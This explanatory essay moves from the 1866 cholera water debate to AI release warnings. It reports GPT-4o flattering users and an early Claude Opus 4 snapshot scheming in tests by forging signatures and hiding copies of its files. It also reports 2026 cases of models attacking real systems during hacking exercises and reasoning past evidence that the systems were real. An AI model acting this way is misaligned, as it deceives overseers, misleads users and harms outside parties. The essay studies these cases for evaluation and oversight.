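He claimed that nineteen out of twenty of the adults who died had drunk no water except what went into their cooking. Teetotallers had done well. The Sons of Phoenix, a temperance society whose 1,250 members all lived in the company's area, had lost two members to cholera, and a similar society had lost five out of 1,400. Their combined rate was 26 deaths per 10,000, against 118 for cholera and diarrhoea in Limehouse as a whole. The difference is real, but 26 is also more than twice the rate for Shoreditch, where most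 people got their water from elsewhere. Members of a temperance society were probably steadier and better fed than their neighbours, and people who give up beer tend to drink a lot of tea, which is made with boiled water.

The district's establishment for pauper children was a harder case. Orton said that four hundred children there drank the company's water all day, and that none had even diarrhoea apart from one who arrived already ill and a consumptive who drank only wine. At the Limehouse death rate, four or five would have died. Perhaps the unfiltered water had gone into some mains and not others, but nobody had traced it. The children's health was just as hard to explain by Orton's own theory, because they breathed the same air as the many people who had died within a hundred yards of the building.

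He also found that deaths among the company's customers fell with height, much as Farr had found for the whole of London in 1849. The death rate was more than 100 per 10,000 below 20 feet, 17 between 40 and 60 feet, and 4 at Stamford Hill, 76 feet up. But he mentioned that Stamford Hill had its own reservoir, higher than the houses, and assumed that it held the same water as Old Ford. If the company filled it from Lea Bridge instead, Stamford Hill's low death rate was evidence that Old Ford's water was to blame.

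Orton thought summer heat had drawn poisonous vapour from the canals and creeks, and an easterly wind had carried it over the East End. In the last week of July he told a sanitary committee the deaths would fall when the weather changed. On 4 August the wind shifted, rain fell, and the deaths declined. His prediction came true, but the company's engineer had met the authorities at Somerset House on 1 August, and Farr believed the company then changed its supply. Two explanations fitted the timing, as they had with the Broad Street pump handle. But the weather had been much the same all over London, and most of London had very little cholera.

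Orton also argued that cholera could not have come from the reservoir, because a married couple had died of it in Bromley, beside the Lea, on 27 June, two weeks before the first deaths in Limehouse. But Snow's theory required an earlier case to contaminate the water, so the couple's deaths counted against Orton's objection.

### Letheby and Radcliffe

Letheby saw that the Bromley couple mattered to the other side's argument, and he attacked that part of it. He was an able chemist and a good debater, which made him an asset to the company. He was also defending his own judgment that the water was safe.

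The *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for London, City of* for 1866 argued that anyone who blamed the water would have to show that cholera matter had entered it and that the outbreak had begun everywhere when the company sent that water out. They would also have to show that the water had not "notably" failed to cause disease anywhere it went, and that people with other water had not suffered in the same way.

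He then described the steps his opponents had assumed. In their account, the couple's discharges went down a privy and through the sewers into the Lea. Diluted in a large volume of water, they travelled upriver against the current to a point opposite an open, rarely used reservoir and soaked into it. Letheby thought many of these steps highly improbable. But the Lea is tidal there, so water regularly flowed upstream, and Tyler's visitors saw how easily foul water leaked into the reservoir. The remaining gap in the evidence was that nobody had found cholera matter in the water, which no one in 1866 knew how to look for.

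Letheby's demand that the water should cause disease wherever it went was too strict. Even in Stepney, the worst district, cholera killed little more than one person in a hundred. An infection that most people escape will always leave some institutions and streets untouched, and he emphasized those. He also remarked that one could blame a shared gas supply just as convincingly. A match between deaths and a network of pipes is weak evidence on its own, but there was already independent evidence against water from South London in 1854, and there was none against gas.

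Letheby preferred the soil theory of Max Pettenkofer, the Munich professor whom Simon had cited in 1856. Pettenkofer accepted that something carried by travellers was necessary for cholera, but he thought it became dangerous only after developing in the right kind of ground. The soil had to be porous and full of excrement, and the groundwater had to have been falling. Letheby pointed out in his report that East London met all these conditions. It stood on gravel, its old sewers leaked, and digging for a new main sewer had been lowering the groundwater for months.

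John Netten Radcliffe, who investigated the epidemic for the Privy Council's medical department, tested this explanation. With help from the geologist William Whitaker, he marked the deaths up to 21 July on a geological map of London. According to the Geological Society, the worst-hit places had the same soil and elevation as others that cholera had hardly touched, but they shared a water supply from Old Ford.

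Radcliffe also addressed the institutions and teetotallers who had escaped, arguing that a few negative facts of limited scope should not outweigh positive facts that applied much more widely. Used carelessly, this argument could excuse ignoring exceptions, but Radcliffe also had surveys of towns across the country, in which he found that cholera and typhoid became widespread only where a faulty water supply spread them. Letheby had no comparable evidence for the soil.

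### The inquiries hedge

Official investigators criticised the company's conduct more harshly than its water. Tyler found "a distinct infringement" of the Act of 1852. But he would not say that the water was the principal cause of the deaths, arguing that any soluble poison would have been very dilute. Snow had answered that objection in 1849 by proposing that the poison consisted of particles.

The commissioners who studied river pollution also condemned the company, and drew attention to insanitary conditions in the East End. A parliamentary committee on the company's affairs drafted a report that fully agreed with Tyler's criticisms, but then added that bad sanitation, among other causes, might explain the spread of the disease just as well.

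Simon, who ran the department that Radcliffe worked for, took both sides. He warned that the water companies held "the power of life and death" and wanted them supervised much more closely. But when he published Radcliffe's report, he added a note asking whether its conclusion required people to have drunk the water. He then offered an explanation in Pettenkofer's terms, in which the water could have caused the epidemic by wetting and fouling the ground. He had made a similar accommodation in his report of 1856.

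Luckin counts only two leading figures, Farr and Frankland, as Radcliffe's unequivocal allies. He adds that ordinary people were sometimes quicker than specialists. One East Londoner found a dead eel rotting in his water pipe and concluded at once that the company had spread the cholera.

### How Farr changed his mind

Farr's letters from July 1866 show that he was ready to blame the water before the inquiries began. After the previous epidemic, he had still thought cholera entered the body mainly through the lungs.

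Farr published his *Report on the cholera epidemic of 1866 in England* in 1868, with Greaves's evidence in an appendix. Eyler notes that Farr now passed quickly over age, income, weather and crowding, which had taken up much of his earlier work, and concentrated on the water. He showed that the epidemic in the East London company's area had risen and fallen at a different rate from those in other companies' areas that year and from earlier London epidemics. He thought it declined suddenly because of changes the company made after his figures became public.

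Farr concluded that the discharges of patients spread cholera, and that they could reach other people by contact, through the air, in sewer vapour or in water. He had long believed in all of these routes. This time he also estimated their effects, attributing at most five deaths per 10,000 people across London to contact, air and sewer vapour together, and the rest to water. On that estimate, water caused at least 111 of the 116 deaths per 10,000 in Stepney.

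New findings in biology made this conclusion easier to accept. Farr had based his theory of non-living ferments on Liebig's chemistry, but in his 1868 report he relied on Louis Pasteur, the French chemist who had shown that living organisms cause fermentation. He also cited Pacini on cholera discharges and Lionel Beale, who had seen corpuscles in cattle plague.

Farr now supposed that each epidemic disease had its own tiny particles, and he called those of cholera "cholrads". Over the next few years he described these particles as more and more like living things. Living things come from others of their kind, so a living cholera particle in a reservoir implied an earlier patient. Farr and Snow had disagreed on this point. Pasteur's work had removed a reason for Farr to doubt what the figures seemed to show, though it gave him no evidence about London's water.

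Farr kept his elevation law in modified form in his reports on both later epidemics, and he went on looking for ways to save it. Having earlier fitted the evidence about water into a theory of air and height, he now made height part of a theory based on water. The Lancet said in 1868 that he had made the water theory "irresistible", but most of his colleagues did not accept it for some years more.

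### Practice changed before opinion

The Act of 1852 had made water companies move their South London intakes and install filters before most doctors accepted Snow's reasons for either change. The next large change in practice followed the 1866 epidemic, and it also came before there was agreement about the cause of cholera. Luckin attributes the demand for stricter control of the companies to public anger at one that had knowingly broken the law, not to general acceptance of Snow's theory.

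Over the next thirty years, inspectors increasingly followed Radcliffe's rule of treating unsafe water as the likely carrier in any widespread outbreak of cholera or typhoid. Frankland kept testing and improving his methods of analysis. This gave London much better supervision of its water without anyone first having to settle what the poison was.

England never had another cholera epidemic. Hardy (1993), in *Cholera, Quarantine and the English Preventive System, 1850-1895*, thinks that good luck and an alert public health service played a significant part. She notes that another epidemic remained possible, because travellers continued to bring cholera into the country after 1870 and water still spread typhoid in parts of it into the 1890s. The Medical Officer of Health for London County Council had come close to crediting the water supply alone, in a report that blamed the heavy losses of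 1849, 1854 and 1866 on neglect of filtration.

Officials concentrated on the ports because they were still unsure how water spread cholera and how well their filters worked. New Port Sanitary Authorities were part of a system of watching for infected arrivals, isolating the sick and disinfecting. This system allowed Britain to avoid the long quarantines it opposed for trade reasons. By 1893 international conferences had adopted the English methods. Snow's theory supported isolating patients and disinfecting their linen, but so did several other theories.

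### When specialists agreed

Specialists were divided over Snow's explanation in 1866, and the minority who accepted it grew over the next two decades, so their agreement cannot be dated to a single year. According to a historical account in *London's Pulse*, a collection of medical officers' reports, Simon accepted in the late 1870s that each contagion must involve a specific living organism. The Medical Officer of Health for Camberwell wrote in a later report that Radcliffe had shown the cause of the 1866 outbreak "with almost mathematical precision". The officer accepted as fact that foul drinking water carried the poison in a large number of cases, but he did not say it did so in all.

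*On Some Points Connected with Cholera* reported in August 1889 that the water theory had more supporters than any other, which implies that the theory was still contested. Opinion in England therefore shifted sometime between the late 1860s and the late 1880s, twenty to forty years after Snow's first pamphlet.

Doctors soon forgot how long they had taken to accept Snow's evidence. In 1894 the Glasgow professor W. T. Gairdner wrote in a foreword to the English translation of Koch's essays that, since Snow published his researches and the General Register Office adopted them, "there has never been much doubt among us" that water carried cholera. In fact, doubt was still common among London's medical officers in 1866. A year after Gairdner's foreword, the article *A Forgotten Medical Hero* supported a campaign by the physician Sir Richard Quain for a memorial to Snow. It suggested that perhaps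 not one doctor in a dozen under forty had heard of him, although every one of them now used his discovery.

### Koch, Pettenkofer and Hamburg

Robert Koch identified the cholera bacterium in 1883 and grew it in pure culture in India early the next year. Other researchers soon reported the same organism in the mouths of healthy people and in the water of places without cholera. These would have been serious objections, but Koch says investigators quickly refuted them. Doctors then found the bacterium repeatedly in epidemics in France, Italy, Spain and South America. By 1893 Koch considered its presence an infallible sign of the disease.

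Koch's cultures let doctors tell the cholera vibrio from similar organisms, which Hassall could not do in 1855. It was harder to settle whether the vibrio alone could cause an epidemic. Pettenkofer accepted that the bacterium played a part but kept his soil theory, arguing that an epidemic also required suitable ground and weather.

The strongest evidence against him came from Hamburg, where cholera killed more than 8,000 people in 1892. Hamburg, Altona and Wandsbek were in effect one city with three water supplies:

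| Place | Source of water | Filtered? | Cholera in 1892 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | Elbe, above the city | No | Terrible |
| Altona | Elbe, below the city | Yes | Very little, apart from cases brought from Hamburg |
| Wandsbek | A lake with almost no sewage | Yes | Very little, apart from cases brought from Hamburg |

In one street on the boundary between Hamburg and Altona, people on the Hamburg side caught cholera and those on the Altona side did not, though the soil, sewers, buildings and population were the same on both sides. A crowded group of workers' houses called the Hamburger Platz belonged to Hamburg but had Altona's water. It had no cholera, while people fell ill and died in the Hamburg houses all around it. Koch called this a kind of experiment that had performed itself on more than a hundred thousand people.

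The 1892 comparison of Hamburg and Altona resembled Snow's in South London, but improved on it in one important way. The Lambeth company's water had come from a cleaner stretch of river, so a critic could say that filth in general had made the difference. In 1892 Altona had the safer water even though its intake lay downstream of the waste of nearly 800,000 people, while the water at Hamburg's intake was still comparatively clean. Koch explained that a sand filter works through the layer of mud that settles on the sand, which traps particles but lets dissolved matter through almost unchanged. Altona's customers therefore drank much of what the sewage had left dissolved in the river and stayed well, so the danger must have been something the mud could catch.

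Koch thought the bacteria had most likely reached Hamburg's water from cholera patients on barges anchored near the intake, though he didn't claim to have seen how it happened. He also objected to the nickname "drinking-water fanatic", since he believed that the disease could pass directly between people and by many other carriers. This view was closer to Snow's own than to the theory critics had attributed to Snow, that cholera spread only through water.

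Pettenkofer conceded that unfiltered water had played a part, but suggested that it had done so by carrying dirt into Hamburg's houses, streets and soil, which made conditions there suitable for the germ. This was another attempt to accommodate the evidence, and it was close to what Simon had proposed for East London. Koch replied that tap water carried very little dirt compared with what people and animals left behind every day, and that Hamburg had some of the best sewers in the world to remove it. Pettenkofer's explanation also did not account for why cholera affected neighbours on the same soil so differently.

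In the same year Pettenkofer drank a culture of the bacterium to show that it was harmless without the right conditions. The Geological Society says that he had symptoms for about a week. He survived, but so had most of the men who tasted cholera discharges earlier in the century, and his survival proves as little as theirs. If anything, his illness counted against his theory, since the germ had not passed through soil, as the theory required. Koch did not expect to convert Pettenkofer's followers, but he observed that they would now have to accept that filtration was very useful, and sometimes indispensable, however they explained its effect.

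## Two warnings before AI releases in 2025

The argument over cholera lasted decades, but an AI developer usually has to judge a warning before a release. In the spring of 2025, testers told OpenAI and Anthropic that something was wrong with a model each company was about to release. OpenAI released its model anyway and withdrew it within days. Anthropic retrained its model, then released it without repeating the tests that had produced the warning.

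### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. A sycophantic model puts winning people's approval above everything else, usually by flattering them and agreeing too easily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was "proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

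The fault came from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with some other changes, weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

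Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from more than 40 current and former employees, whom The New York Times interviewed. The two accounts together give this picture of the evidence before the launch:

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
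| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best of many candidate versions |
| Trial with a small number of users | Which answers people preferred, and whether they came back | Clearly positive |
| Test for sycophancy | | OpenAI had none in its release process |
| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some felt it was slightly off |

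The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. It measured what people liked, so if people like flattery, sycophancy would itself have produced a good result. OpenAI had also trained the model on the same kind of approval. The trial therefore could not rule out sycophancy, just as the chemists of 1866 could not rule out cholera by measuring what was dissolved in the water.

OpenAI considered whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and decided to launch. A week after the release it called this "the wrong call" and said the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measurements. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and the user trial more weight than the testers' judgment (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post about OpenAI's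 account). The mistake is easier to see afterwards, and a company that held back every update whose tone some tester disliked would release very few.

### A finding or a hunch?

According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. If that is right, OpenAI overrode a hunch that the model was slightly off, which nobody could check until someone said what was wrong with it. Snow, by contrast, had told his critics in 1849 what he thought the poison was and how it travelled, so they could look for evidence against him.

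According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, the testers had identified the problem as sycophancy. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found the new version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

The two accounts can both be true. OpenAI says only that the fault was not explicitly flagged in the hands-on testing, and it acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. People may have discussed it on Slack without including it in what the decision-makers read. Either way, OpenAI had enough reason to test for it. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test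 for it in 2022. I would therefore say that OpenAI failed to investigate a warning, which is different from rejecting a measured result.

### The rollback and what followed

Users began complaining at once. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

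OpenAI withdrew the April update quickly, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. But the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. It does not attribute these cases to the April update, which was in use for only a few days.

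OpenAI also changed its release process. It had mostly used tests for problems such as deception to track progress, and they could not stop a launch. The company now promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It added sycophancy tests, planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and said it would announce small updates as well as large ones.

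These promises address the actual mistake, but outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI kept them. Georgetown Law noted that by the end of July the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Commercial pressure also continued. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

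### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The warning Anthropic received that spring was much more specific. The company had hired Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a copy of the model from partway through its development. Apollo was looking for scheming, in which a model deceives the people in charge of it to reach a goal.

Apollo Research's tests give a model work to do in a fictional setting where deception would help it. In one test, the model finds evidence that a different system is about to replace it. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes two main versions of the tests. In the first, the instructions give the model a goal, such as promoting renewable energy, and add that nothing else matters. In the second, they give only the goal. One test also has a version with no goal.

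The early snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In the most extreme run, it forged a legal commitment with fake signatures, drafted a false press release, hid copies of what it took to be its own files, and wrote a script to restore its preferred settings. The script would probably have failed because the model had set it up wrongly. Apollo judged the snapshot incapable of causing a catastrophe this way, but advised against deploying it "either internally or externally" because it deceived so often.

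Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the public report released with the model in May, included this advice. Anthropic said the findings largely matched its own. It thought the main cause was that the snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts far too readily. When instructed, early versions would shop for stolen identities or help plan terrorist attacks. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only dataset in that stage of training that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data and also made several other changes to the training, because it did not think the omission was the only cause.

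Anthropic also pointed out weaknesses in Apollo's tests. Most included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost", none used an ordinary prompt for a helpful and honest assistant, and some details were obviously artificial, such as a company called SocialMedia Co. But the same tests had produced far less deception from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic called the increase highly concerning despite these weaknesses.

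The final version was not put through the same tests before its release. Anthropic wrote that it had no such results for this version, but believed from its own similar scenarios that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an online discussion, called it "a strange choice" not to hire Apollo again.

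Apollo later ran its tests on the released model. Without the extra push, it schemed roughly half as often as the snapshot had, but still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. With the push, there was no significant change, as the model did better on four tasks and worse on three. Anthropic's retraining had therefore helped, but its estimate before the release was somewhat optimistic. The results also fit Anthropic's explanation poorly. If the snapshot had schemed mainly because it obeyed its instructions too readily, one would expect the largest improvement with the push. Perhaps training against harmful instructions might not have affected these tests because an instruction to promote renewable energy is not harmful.

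Apollo also said it was still unsure whether its recommendation had been right or too cautious, since it had not known how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards would surround it. It found it hard to predict how a model would behave in real use from such artificial settings. Apollo now thought it should have recommended finding the origin of the scheming and doing more safety training before any deployment. Anthropic had done much of this. It had not released the snapshot that Apollo warned about, so it did not simply override the advice, but it relied on its own substitute tests to decide that the problem was under control.

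### Do published conclusions follow from the tests?

Two cases cannot show how often developers override warnings. Both are public largely because the companies wrote about them. Nobody has counted the releases in which testers raised a concern, so nobody can calculate a rate, just as Snow could not while he lacked house counts. Many developers publish too little for anyone to make that count. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a study of 30 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) found formal safety and evaluation documents for only four.

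In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked whether developers' published conclusions followed from the test results reported with them. The tests assessed whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The researchers chose three unusually detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared them with a published checklist of what an outside reviewer needs to know. Two analysts judged most of the tests independently, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could comment on the result.

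Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven by none. The best-documented test in the o3 report met at least in part 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini. No report gave concrete conditions under which the developer would accept that its conclusion about the model was wrong. Parkes had made a similar complaint about Snow's theory in 1855.

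Missing details can change what a result seems to mean. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. On a test of practical virology, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. When the test's makers used their harder version, which requires all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35.

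In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) judged the same three companies more harshly. OpenAI had concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, although o3 matched or beat human experts on three of its four biology tests and did well on the fourth. The company didn't explain what result would have led it to a different conclusion. Stein-Perlman also argued that developers often underestimate their models by testing them badly. For example, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research skill, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. He chose such examples because they were striking, so they don't show how common the problem is.

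Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* covered a broader sample of 412 claims, from 68 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, 38.1 per cent of the claims were well supported and 20.1 per cent had no support. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsupported. These figures measure whether a reader can verify a claim, so an unsupported claim may still be true.

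A developer can also publish an unwelcome result without giving it much weight. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared a 2026 Anthropic report with four earlier Anthropic reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google. The 2026 report included a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers thought the report had a reassuring headline and drew little attention to this and other declines. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some respects.

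Weak evidence can also lead a developer to be more careful. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers' biological tests and found many too opaque to interpret. In one of Anthropic's own trials, people with only the internet scored 25 per cent. The threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline, or 125 per cent, and Anthropic did not say whether such a score was possible. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic's precaution largely justified, because the tests were inconclusive and the danger was plausible. Within about three months of his first review, Stein-Perlman reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that OpenAI, Google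 DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic in saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

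## How Anthropic changed its reading of four security incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. On 30 July it put most of the blame on the set-up of the tests. On 9 September it concluded that the models had also been misaligned. It had found one more incident by then, but it changed its mind mainly because it had examined the earlier ones in new ways.

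On 21 July OpenAI announced that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, the models were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. After this announcement, Anthropic began going through its own records on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to its 30 July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

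### Seven runs that reached real systems

All the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by a contractor, Irregular. In these exercises, testers hide secret information on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and find it. Anthropic told each model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, because the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do.

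In August, while collecting records for outside investigators, Anthropic noticed that its first search had missed some runs. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, copied user data and deleted records | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
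| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into an outside organisation's system after its own target had shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
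| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacked an outside organisation's system after accidentally putting its own target out of reach | The model used up its allowance of text |

Six of these seven runs came from the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed in July, or about one in 23,500. That rate is less reassuring than it sounds because it has the same defect as Snow's early counts. Anthropic did not say in how many of the other runs a model had reached the internet, so nobody can calculate how often models attacked a real system when they had the opportunity.

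### The July reading

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. This judgment was reasonable because Anthropic had ordered the models to attack something, told them they could not reach the internet, and not said which machines were off limits. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a target that looked real was not necessarily real. Anthropic also saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

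Even so, Anthropic criticised some of the conduct. Mythos 5 had gone to such lengths to publish its package that a human participant would probably have realised the exercise was over. Anthropic said this fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed. It also criticised Opus 4.7 for carrying on after recognising that its target was real. The company was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. Anthropic wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, though three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

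The claim about what the models believed was the weak point. Anthropic based it on the chain of thought, in which Mythos 5 had repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. But the July report also described reasoning that didn't look like an honest mistake. Early in the run, the model had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the worry, partly because the systems it found gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them. Farr's report of 1852 had likewise included figures, for Westminster and St Olave, that counted against his own law.

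Critics outside the company soon objected that nobody can reliably find out what a model believes, and that a chain of thought leaves out much of what determines a model's actions. They suspected that the models adopted whatever belief let them finish the task. They also rejected the comparison between the three models, since each had faced a different test, and pointed out that the research model had scanned some 9,000 targets before it behaved well. One critic proposed inserting a thought into the record that this looked like the real world, to see whether the attack stopped. Other readers defended the company, arguing that the models had not set out to harm real people and that a confused model should be easier to guard against than one that knows what it is doing and doesn't care.

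By 31 August, the date of its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had partly changed its reading of the incidents. It now attributed them both to poor operational security and to the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had not yet decided whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. It also asked its testing partners to write boundaries as orders that would still apply if someone had left the connection open, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements that the model has no access.

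### The September reading

Anthropic withdrew its July claim on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, pressing on with a task even when this could cause harm.

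| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | The set-up of the tests | The set-up of the tests, and misalignment that it exposed |
| Mythos 5 | Believed it was in a simulation, but went too far | Explained away strong evidence that it was not, and acted recklessly |
| Research model | Stopped when it saw that a target was real, an encouraging sign | Stopped, but perhaps by luck |
| Opus 4.7 | Knew the target was real and assumed it was part of the exercise | The same, and recklessly never checked whether it had permission |
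| Main evidence | The record of each run, including the chain of thought | The same records, plus reruns, questions to the models, fresh copies and the models' internals |

Anthropic analysed only the first three incidents in this depth. It took a preliminary look at the fourth, which involved Opus 4.6, and did not think it was worse than the others.

### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

To find out whether Mythos 5 could tell a real system from a simulated one, Anthropic took the outputs that the model had received from other computers during the run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in three places, about 1 per cent of the time. It had treated 72 per cent of the outputs as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other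 27 per cent.

This comparison exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies whether each output was real, while nobody had asked the original model. The copies also hadn't seen the instructions that ruled out internet access, which gave the original model a reason to treat convincing outputs as simulated. The experiment therefore shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system, but not that it was wrong to discount every one of them.

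A similar comparison for the research model is fairer, because that model had spent part of its run investigating whether the internet was real. Fresh copies of the model judged 66 per cent of what it found in that period to be evidence of a real system, compared with 31 per cent for the model itself. The model did have some reason for doubt, because a few replies came back implausibly fast. When Anthropic later accused it of bias, it admitted this at least partly every time.

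Anthropic also paused the record of the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish its package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published the package, more than 1,300 actions later, that figure was close to zero. In between, it had seen much more evidence that the internet was real, so it should have acknowledged the possibility more often. The model admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Because the answers changed with the wording of the question, they are poor evidence of any settled belief.

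### Rerunning the attack with different evidence

The best test of the July explanation was a resampling experiment. In resampling, researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing the evidence that came before that point, and see whether its actions change. An AI developer can rerun a decision many times with one thing changed, whereas Snow could not repeat the summer of 1854 with the two companies' water supplies swapped.

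If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. Anthropic went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and edited the evidence to make the systems look more real or more fake. With the more realistic evidence, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went on acting outside its test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. Similar edits at an earlier point also made no clear difference to its actions. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package library or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

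Mythos 5 did act differently when it was certain that the machine was real. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Strong evidence alone had not stopped it. This is hard to reconcile with an innocent misunderstanding, but a model indifferent to real harm would not have changed its behaviour either.

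Anthropic suspected that the model carried on partly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns. When three of the model's own turns came in between, it stopped in 40 per cent. It never stopped without a reminder. The other two models showed the same pattern.

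These experiments have limits. Each rerun began in the middle of an attack, so the model may have been continuing earlier misconduct rather than making a new choice. In the longer reruns, another AI model simulated the replies from the outside world, and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. The main finding about Mythos 5 comes from such a comparison, which showed no difference.

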